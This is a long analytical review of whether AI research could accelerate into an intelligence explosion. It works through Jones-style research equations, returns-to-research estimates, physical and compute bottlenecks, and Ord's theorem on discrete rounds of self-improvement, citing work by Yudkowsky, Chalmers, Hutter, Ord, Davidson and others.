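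Yudkowsky saw no reason why difficulty should rise by exactly that much. Human engineers, who never got any faster, had kept Moore's law going for decades. If the work had been getting so much harder all along, their progress should have slowed. To cancel out the AIs' speed, the difficulty would have to start rising more steeply just as the AIs took over, which would be a strange coincidence. But chipmakers invested far more researcher-hours over time, as Yudkowsky notes, so each doubling took more work than the last. The history of chips is evidence against an h of 2 only if the work per doubling grew more slowly than chip speed.

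He also asks whether minds that run a million times as fast as people would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computers. In that time they would have 1.5 million subjective years to think, and it is hard to believe that designing any chip would take that much thought. But they might still spend 18 months waiting for a factory, so the example is much better evidence about how much thinking the work requires than about how much physical time it takes.

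### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Everything described so far could happen without any AI becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls the runaway growth in speed a "speed explosion" and says it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the two would work especially well together.

In his example, a machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four physical years. Without the increase in speed, intelligence would grow more modestly, by 10% every two years, and would take about 14.5 years to double.

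Measured in the machines' own time, growth would stay at that modest rate throughout. After 20 generations, the machines would be about a million times as fast as the first one, but only 6.7 times as intelligent on whatever scale the 10% refers to. Reaching that level would take 40 years of their own time but only four years of physical time, with most of the increase in the last few months. An intelligence explosion in physical time can therefore be slow, steady improvement in the machines' subjective time.

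It isn't always easy to separate speed from intelligence. Chalmers initially assumes that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. But in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to critics, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says it would be as far above people as people are above dogs, if not further. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so hundreds of minds working 158 million times as fast as a person could match the feat without having any ideas that a human genius couldn't have had.

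Hutter gives tic-tac-toe as an example where speed doesn't help, since a perfect player can't play any better with more time. In chess, however, perfect play exists in theory but takes far too much computation, so a faster program can keep getting closer to it. He also asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent.

Whether progress looks like a singularity can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Hutter points out that if we measure the same skill as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity when the program becomes perfect, even though the program's behavior is the same. Thinking speed is easier to interpret than skill, at least in a simulated brain.

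### What insiders and outsiders would notice

Hutter suggests that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone observing it. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world (insiders), with ordinary people (outsiders) watching, and asks what each group would notice as the computers became more powerful.

If faster computers sped up the whole virtual world evenly, the insiders would notice no change within it, because their clocks, their conversations and everything else around them would speed up along with their thoughts. They could detect the speedup only by looking out at the physical world, which would seem to slow down. If the speed went to infinity in finite physical time, as in Yudkowsky's series, the physical world would seem to slow almost to a halt while the insiders lived through an endless future.

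Uneven speedups have different effects:

- If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per subjective year. Its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking longer about the same information.
- If only its environment speeds up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to consider it. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who start to reply faster. They improve your work, but only up to the point where you can't keep up with them.
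- If the extra computing power goes into more minds at the same speed, no individual becomes faster. The society may still produce more inventions per year, and might even become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

An AI that does research on AI would fall somewhere between the case where everything speeds up equally and the case where only its mind does. Faster chips would speed up its thinking and any experiments that run on the same kind of chip, but not the people it deals with or the factories it depends on. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would wait 30 subjective days for the result of a one-day laboratory test, so it could easily tell that its surroundings hadn't sped up as much as its thinking.

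Chalmers makes a similar point in his 2012 reply. He accepts that a uniform speedup might be undetectable from inside, but expects the insiders to have slower processes to compare themselves with. He adds that better algorithms would visibly change how the insiders think, even during a speed explosion.

Hutter's argument about insiders has another gap, because the extra computing power that makes minds faster or more numerous in his examples could also make each mind more capable. Later in the same paper, he expects competition to produce increasingly intelligent agents. Such an agent could notice the change by trying problems its predecessors couldn't solve. If it solved in a subjective week a problem they had failed to solve in a subjective century, it would have good evidence of an intelligence explosion, even if its clocks had sped up with it.

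Hutter expects outsiders to lose the ability to understand the insiders in stages. At first they could record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would also be too slow, and they could measure only broad statistics. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise, so an advanced virtual society might look like noise from outside.

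But outsiders can see what the insiders achieve without following their thoughts. Hutter himself says the insiders would provide blueprints for better computers, which factories in the physical world would build. People could measure how fast those computers ran, and they could use a new drug or check a mathematical proof without knowing how the insiders found it. The argument about noise applies to messages between insiders, but anything they want a factory or a customer to use has to be readable.

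Hutter also distinguishes an explosion that stays within a fixed amount of matter from one that converts more and more matter into computers. In the second case, outsiders would soon compete with the insiders for resources, and would certainly notice. Chalmers thinks even the contained kind would probably affect the outside world, but he agrees with Hutter that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

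In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questions whether people would ever suddenly become unable to understand the changes around them. Foragers living near farmers, and farmers living near industrial cities, found changes harder to follow as they got faster, but never reached a sharp point where understanding became impossible. The comparison is better evidence that the loss of understanding would be gradual than that it would be slow, because farmers and factory workers thought at about the same speed.

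Even when outsiders can see the results, they still have to tell speed from intelligence. If a new AI solves a famous problem in a day, it may have had a better idea, or it may have done ten years of ordinary work. To find out, people could give the new AI and its predecessor the same amount of subjective time on problems whose answers people can check. If both do equally well, the new AI is only faster. This comparison would work until the AIs could solve every problem people can set or check. After that, Hutter's doubts about the outsiders seem justified.

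## Do new ideas become harder to find faster than AI researchers improve?

Better AI systems can do more research, but the remaining discoveries may also be harder to make. AI progress can speed itself up only if the AIs improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Most attempts to work out whether this will happen start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

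### Jones's research equation

Applied to AI, the equation describes algorithmic efficiency, A. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. As a simple example, they say better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Jones's equation for how fast A rises is:

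dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.
- λ sets how much it helps to add researchers. It is normally below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each year.

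If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. Ord notes that Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth.

Between 1948 and 2014, American research input grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by only 1.41%. This seems consistent with new ideas becoming harder to find, but *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found that these figures give only weak evidence that the research affected productivity at all. Using them to measure how quickly ideas run out requires assuming that it did.

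### When the AIs are the researchers

AI research differs from most other research because its product can do the next round of the work. Ord therefore replaces the number of researchers with AI labour, which he sets equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA. If efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much labour. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

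With compute fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to A<sup>r</sup>, where r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effect of AI labour by 2<sup>λ</sup> but makes the next doubling 2<sup>β</sup> times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster only if λ is larger than β.

| r | Years for the first four doublings, if the first takes one year | What happens if r never changes |
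|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Singularity after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | Singularity after 2 years |

The singularities depend on the assumption that progress follows a fixed power of A. If progress were instead proportional to A × log A, an example Ord gives, efficiency would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time.

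He also points out that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so the equation describes an "efficiency explosion". He treats this as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Substituting L = CA also assumes that a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model reduces the compute needed to run it. This is not necessarily true, and a lab gets more AI labour from the same chips only if the model takes less compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of their model that treats training efficiency and running efficiency separately.

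### Another measure called r

In their 2025 Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. They also use the letter r, but for the number of times AI software doubles when research input doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation.

The threshold for acceleration is 1 on both definitions, because λ/β and 1 + λ − β both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Away from the threshold, the two values differ. For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, so λ/β is 1.25 and Ord's r is 1.08. From here on, "returns to research" means λ/β, and r keeps Ord's meaning.

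Returns of 1.25 are above the threshold, but with these values each doubling of efficiency would take only about 5% less time than the one before. Efficiency would have to rise nearly 6,000-fold before the doubling time halved. We can tell from the returns whether progress accelerates, but we also need λ to tell how sharply.

### Estimates from the history of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, for which they had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. For each of the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

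| Software | Improvement in efficiency | Returns to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
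| Linear programming, used to allocate limited resources | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The SAT solver estimate is also one of the least well supported, because it combines a remark in another paper that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips. The chess estimate is below 1, but by little more than one standard error.

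Estimates of returns to research depend as much on the method as on the data. A simple method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For chess this gives 2.4, almost three times the figure that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting a model to the whole history. The simple method works only if both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough to settle into a fixed relationship.

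Counting authors also leaves out other causes of progress. If researchers had more computing power for their experiments each year, some of the improvement came from the computers, and the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people may put more effort into a field that is already progressing.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the returns for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from evidence on past research and adjusted it for the need to run experiments and for AIs getting smarter as well as more numerous. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all the research. But they draw heavily on a 2024 analysis led by Besiroglu, a co-author of the chess estimate, so their figure does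 not independently confirm that estimate.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate a 60% chance that AIs would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, with no increase in compute. Most of that 60% doesn't depend on progress continuing to accelerate after an initial speed-up. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would take six years at its recent pace to match three years of overall progress. Their median assumption is that software progress becomes eight times as fast as soon as AI takes over the research. At that constant pace, the six years of progress would take nine months.

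In their model, returns also fall steadily as software approaches the limit of possible improvement. If returns start at 1.2 and reach zero at the limit, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, progress would accelerate for only five or six doublings and then slow down, though it could still be much faster than today.

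Software could also accelerate with help from other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that models a network of technologies improving one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Neither technology would accelerate alone. But if both improved by 1%, research on each would speed up by 1.1%, enough for the pair to accelerate together. Low returns in software therefore wouldn't rule out an explosion that also involved hardware, though the hardware would take longer to build.

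### More copies or faster copies

If a lab doubles its number of AI researchers, progress rises by a factor of only 2<sup>λ</sup>, because some of them duplicate work or wait for each other's results. If instead every researcher thinks twice as fast, the team does the same work in the same order, without any extra duplication. It finishes in half the physical time, as long as everything it waits for, such as experiments, also runs twice as fast. Doubling the speed therefore doubles progress, as if λ were 1, and r becomes 2 − β.

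When all the extra efficiency goes into speed, r determines h, the factor by which the thinking needed for each doubling grows. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as much physical time as the one before, and the AIs think twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so h = 2<sup>2−r</sup>. If r is 2, h is 1, as in Yudkowsky's original series. If r is 1, h is 2, and every doubling takes the same amount of physical time.

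Since r is 2 − β in this case, h is simply 2<sup>β</sup>. So if ideas get harder to find at all, each doubling takes the AIs more subjective time than the last, even if progress is accelerating by the calendar. Stockfish's estimated values, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, show how much the choice between speed and copies could matter:

| Use of the extra efficiency | r | Physical time for each doubling, compared with the last | Subjective time for one copy |
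|---|---|---|---|
| More copies at the same speed | 0.92 | 6% more | 6% more |
| The same number of copies, thinking faster | 1.52 | 30% less | 39% more |

Even if ideas are equally hard to find, progress slows down if the lab adds copies but accelerates toward a singularity if it speeds them up. These are only illustrations, because chess software isn't AI research and the estimate of λ describes tests rather than researchers.

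A real lab would probably get some of each. Epoch AI estimates that the time per token rises with the square root of a model's size. If so, a new method that let a model a quarter of the size do the same work would make each copy run about twice as fast and let the lab run about twice as many copies. The penalty would then apply only to the doubling in the number of copies. Estimates that treat all AI labour as extra researchers may therefore understate the chance of acceleration in physical time.

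### Could an explosion happen on fixed compute?

Hutter expected a society of software minds running on a fixed amount of computing power to keep producing inventions, fashions and art, but he wrote that an intelligence explosion in such a society "even with algorithmic improvements seems implausible".

He doesn't support this with a calculation. He comes closest to giving a reason when he discusses a related case, in which a growing society adds minds without giving each one more computing power. He says this limit would bound each mind's intelligence, whatever its algorithms. That is reasonable, but an intelligence explosion could still make the minds far more intelligent before they reached the bound.

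Davidson and Houlden agree that there must be a limit, and disagree with Hutter mainly about how far away it is. They guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) after AI automates research. About four of those orders of magnitude would bring AI training up to the efficiency of human learning, and they say their estimate of the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork.

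Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. If better algorithms let a lab run a million times as many copies of the same AI, that would be an efficiency explosion in Ord's sense, but not the rise in intelligence that Hutter asks about.

Recent history gives some support to both sides. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen by two-thirds each year, so algorithms can improve a great deal. But labs were also using far more compute during that time, and many of the gains appear only in large training runs.

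Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute is 100 and efficiency rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Further gains in efficiency add nothing until the lab gets more compute.

Labs may have found methods that suit large training runs simply because they expected their runs to grow. AIs confined to a fixed set of chips would have reason to look for methods that use those chips better. Nobody has tested how much progress that search could make.

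### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to produce an acceleration that sustains itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their test is the same as asking whether λ/β exceeds 1, except that they don't assume that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. Instead, they follow an improvement around the loop:

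1. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. Efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1.
2. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. This figure comes from the effect of extra training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect.
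3. More capable models add to research effort. Almost no evidence exists on how much each point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much it would have to add. The answer is about 15%.

To estimate how much a point adds in practice, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

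Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9% is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and their work is only one input to research. They also cite a separate METR experiment suggesting that agents run out of ideas quickly. In the NanoGPT contest, agents found some speed-ups cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

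The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of model development, that efficiency has been rising tenfold a year. If research input has only tripled each year, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But they calculated the returns by dividing one growth rate by another, and for chess that method gave a figure nearly three times too high. An error of that size would raise the threshold above 40%. The calculation also leaves out the effect of labs spending the money they earn from better AI on more chips, because that feedback is slower.

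An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as models improve, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is already above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each would have added about 9%.

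## Which steps take physical time however fast the AI thinks?

A fast enough AI might design a chip in two minutes, as the 20th doubling in Yudkowsky's series requires, but a factory couldn't make one in that time. Many steps in research take as long for a fast mind as for a slow one:

- **Training runs.** The steps of a training run have to happen in order, so its length depends on the chips and the training method, not on how fast the designer thinks.
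- **Experiments on scarce compute.** A lab has a limited number of chips. If its researchers have ten times as many ideas to test, most of the ideas will wait in a queue.
- **Chip manufacture.** A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps in a fixed order, which takes months.
- **Construction.** New data centres and chip factories need foundations, power lines and machinery. Concrete alone normally takes about four weeks to reach the strength that engineers design for.
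- **Tests on people.** A medical trial that asks how many patients are alive after five years takes five years.

### A cycle with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting

Suppose an AI that thinks at human speed spends 60 days of a 100-day research cycle thinking and 40 days waiting for experiments and training runs. If it thinks ten times as fast, the thinking takes 6 days but the waiting still takes 40, so the cycle takes 46 days. Progress is then 100/46, or about 2.2, times as fast in calendar time.

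Those 46 days are 460 subjective days for the AI, which spends 400 of them waiting. A cycle used to take 100 subjective days, so progress is now 4.6 times slower in subjective time.

| Speed ratio | Physical days per cycle | Speed-up by the calendar | Subjective days per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.4 | 140 |
| 10 | 46 | 2.2 | 460 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 2.46 | 4,060 |
| 1,000 | 40.06 | 2.496 | 40,060 |

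However fast the AI thinks, the cycle takes at least 40 days, so progress can be at most 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Going from ten to 1,000 times human speed saves only six more days, while halving the waiting would save 20.

While it waits, the AI could do any thinking for the next cycle that doesn't depend on the results. But even if it did all of its thinking during the waits, each cycle would still take 40 days.

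### Can a cleverer researcher shorten the waiting?

The 40 days in the example are fixed, but real researchers can sometimes avoid a wait. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, imagines an AI that studies chip manufacture and has to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. The AI might get the same information sooner from a small, clever experiment. Loosemore accepts that nobody can know in advance which slow steps have such shortcuts.

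Loosemore's main argument starts from the fact that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If experiments were already running as fast as physics allows, labs would have reached both limits at the same time, a coincidence he finds implausible. He expects that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment, so he doubts that slow experiments would stop AI from making discoveries 1,000 times as fast as people do.

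This is a good reason to expect some shortcuts, but it doesn't support a thousandfold speed-up. People rarely complain about waits that are short compared with their own thinking time. A scientist who needs three weeks to interpret a result hardly notices that the test took a day. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish the interpretation in half an hour, and the test would take up nearly the whole cycle. To run the 100-day cycle 1,000 times as fast, the AI would have to fit all the thinking and waiting into 2.4 hours, which means cutting the waiting at least 400-fold.

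The effect of a wait also depends on whether it happens once or in every round. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a fixed lag of a few years between extra AI research and the resulting technology would delay a burst of technological progress but not cancel it. Suppose every invention needs three years of testing and construction. If AIs can keep inventing in the meantime, the first products arrive three years late and the rest follow at the full rate. But if each round of research needs the previous round's product, the three-year wait recurs in every round.

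### How long one round takes

The length of a round, its generation time, depends on which part of the AI the loop changes. Ord estimates seconds for designing a better scaffold and months for designing better pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. The top of Ord's range is decades, for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

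| What the loop changes | Example | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| A small network's design | Karpathy's autoresearch | 5 minutes |
| A scaffold | Ord's estimate for the design work | Seconds |
| A scaffold | AIDE², including tests | About 2 hours |
| A scaffold or the weights of a fairly small model | RSI-Env | Up to 3 hours |
| A large model's pretraining | Ord's estimate | Months |
| The way factories print chips | Ord's estimate | Decades |

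An AI can write a new scaffold in seconds, but AIDE² needed about two hours per rewrite because it also had to test whether the new scaffold was better. Testing can take much longer than design even in the fastest loops.

For large models, each round of improvement takes at least as long as the training run. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining on 2,048 GPUs, or about 54 days of continuous running. The leading American labs rarely publish comparable figures, so it is hard to know how long their current runs take. Preparing the data, running trial experiments and training the model further after pretraining all add time to the round.

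Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, though a more efficient training method can. If a new method halves the compute needed to train an equally good model, the same chips finish in half the time. Six such halvings would cut a 54-day run to about 20 hours. A lab might instead keep the run at 54 days and train a much better model, so each round would achieve more without getting shorter. Ord expects training times to reach some minimum that further improvements can't reduce.

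The fast loops can't replace the slow ones, because gains from the fast loops would soon run out if nothing else improved. Ord makes this argument about scaffolds.

### Growth in steps

Many models of self-improvement treat it as continuous, although each new AI arrives only when a round of improvement is complete. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are so short that a continuous model works well, but a step in AI research may last months or years.

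Suppose each round takes one month and adds the square of the AI's current ability, on some scale where it starts at 1. After successive months its ability is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After six months it is over 10 trillion. This is much faster than exponential growth, because each round multiplies ability by a larger number than the last. But ability is finite on every date. A continuous model with the same rule, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity after one month.

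The time it takes ability to double can shrink towards zero even though the generation time stays the same. In the sixth month of the example, ability doubles more than 21 times, an average of once every day and a half, but the whole gain arrives at the end of the month, when the new AI appears.

A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would keep growing faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

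### Ord's theorem

To find out when a loop made of separate rounds can have a singularity, Ord follows two quantities. T<sub>n</sub> is how long the nth round takes, and ΔA<sub>n</sub> is how much ability it adds. He proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
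- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … add up to infinity, so that ability eventually passes every finite level.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the Zeno condition fails. Then only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so ability is still finite.
2. Suppose the boundlessness condition fails. Then ability never passes some fixed level, even after infinitely many rounds.
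3. Suppose both hold, and call the total of all the generation times t<sub>∞</sub>. Choose any level of ability, however high. Because the gains have no bound, some finite number of rounds is enough to pass it, and those rounds finish before t<sub>∞</sub>. Ability therefore passes every finite level before t<sub>∞</sub>, which is what a singularity means.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as the 40 days of waiting in the earlier example, the times add up to infinity and the Zeno condition fails, however large the gains in each round. Small gains are enough if the rounds get short quickly. For example, if each round adds 1 to ability and the rounds take a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, ability reaches infinity after two months.

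Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the boundary is. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first and multiplies ability A by 2<sup>A</sup>, yet the loop has no singularity. The other does have one, although its nth round adds only 1/n to ability and takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> of the time of the first. At the thousandth round, the time per round differs by only about 7% between the two loops.

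As Ord acknowledges, nobody could measure a real lab's progress precisely enough to tell such loops apart. His theorem is more useful for ruling out a true singularity, because he thinks it very unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short.

The choice of measure can also produce an infinity, as with Hutter's chess scale. Ord says METR's time horizon would go to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, even if it still lacked abilities those tasks don't test.

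### The phases Ord expects

The 100-day cycle can put numbers on the phases that Ord expects when generation times have a minimum. Suppose each round makes AI 50% better, and the AI gradually takes over the thinking:

1. While people do all the research, rounds take 100 days and AI becomes 4.4 times as good each year.
2. As AI takes over, growth is faster than exponential. By the time the AI thinks ten times as fast as a person, rounds take 46 days and AI becomes about 25 times as good in a year.
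3. Once rounds take close to 40 days, growth is exponential again, at about 40-fold a year.
4. The gains per round shrink as AI approaches a ceiling, and ability levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each round adds a constant percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round added a constant amount, growth would become linear. The ceiling in the last phase could come from the laws of physics, but it could also be much lower. For example, Ord suggests it could come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of good training data on some subjects.

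The minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be fast. At 40 days a round, the AI in this example would improve 1,600-fold in two years.

### Does compute for experiments cap the speed-up?

A lab with a fixed number of chips can have more AI researchers, and make them faster and smarter, without being able to run more experiments. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out this objection and responds to it. Sceptics say that AI research is empirical, so an idea has to be tested to know whether it works. They accept that careful planning gets more out of each experiment, but argue that this helps only up to a point. After that, good ideas become harder to find, each advance needs more experiments, and progress slows.

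Economists describe the same problem with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking, and α is the weight given to compute. ρ measures how well compute and thinking can replace each other. When compute is fixed, more thinking can raise the pace without limit if ρ is zero or more, but only up to a limit if ρ is negative.

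The cycle of 60 and 40 days fits this formula exactly when ρ = −1 and α = 0.4. The table uses α = 0.5, as Davidson does, and holds compute fixed.

| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much thinking | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson was responding to a post in which Epoch AI noted that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research and used other industries as a guide. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to six times its present pace. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits of roughly two to 100 times the present pace.

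He thinks all of these are poor guides to AI research, for several reasons:

- The studies usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by factors of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.
- They measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that replacing every researcher with one as good as the company's best would make progress six times as fast.
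- Factories can reorganise to make better use of extra workers, so estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.
- Researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AIs of a given ability.

A sceptic can reply to the last point that small experiments mislead, so experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Doubling efficiency doesn't help then, because the lab uses the gain to make its biggest models better and the experiments have to keep up. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run. That is evidence against a very tight limit. But labs also hired many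 more researchers in that time, so a shortage of large experiments may have slowed progress without stopping it.

Davidson's strongest claim is that a low limit is implausible in itself. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived at today's labs with no new chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every piece of software involved. He finds a limit below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This argument is nearly circular, because someone who expects experiments to be the bottleneck will also expect a low limit. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

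If Davidson is right about ρ, shortages of compute would matter little early in an explosion and a lot later. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the speed-up is 10-fold at a ρ of −0.2 and 32-fold at a ρ of 0. With 100,000 times as much, the speed-ups are 20-fold and 316-fold. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, without new hardware.

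### What the labs' own spending suggests

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) later tried to measure this trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper in that period while wages rose. A lab that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, while a lab that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio.

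Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means that thinking can largely replace compute, and a σ below 1 means that compute sets a limit. They got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

- When they counted total research compute, σ was 2.58, so no limit would apply.
- When they counted how many experiments of near-frontier size the compute could pay for, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

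The answers differ because, relative to the cost of a researcher, a fixed amount of computing got cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive as the largest models grew.

Neither estimate is strong. The data contain only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending, that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This assumption most weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed much.

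Whitfill and Wu's theory is more informative than their data because it connects the dispute to the returns to research. If σ is above 1, software can improve explosively whenever the returns exceed 1, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. They consider this unlikely because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

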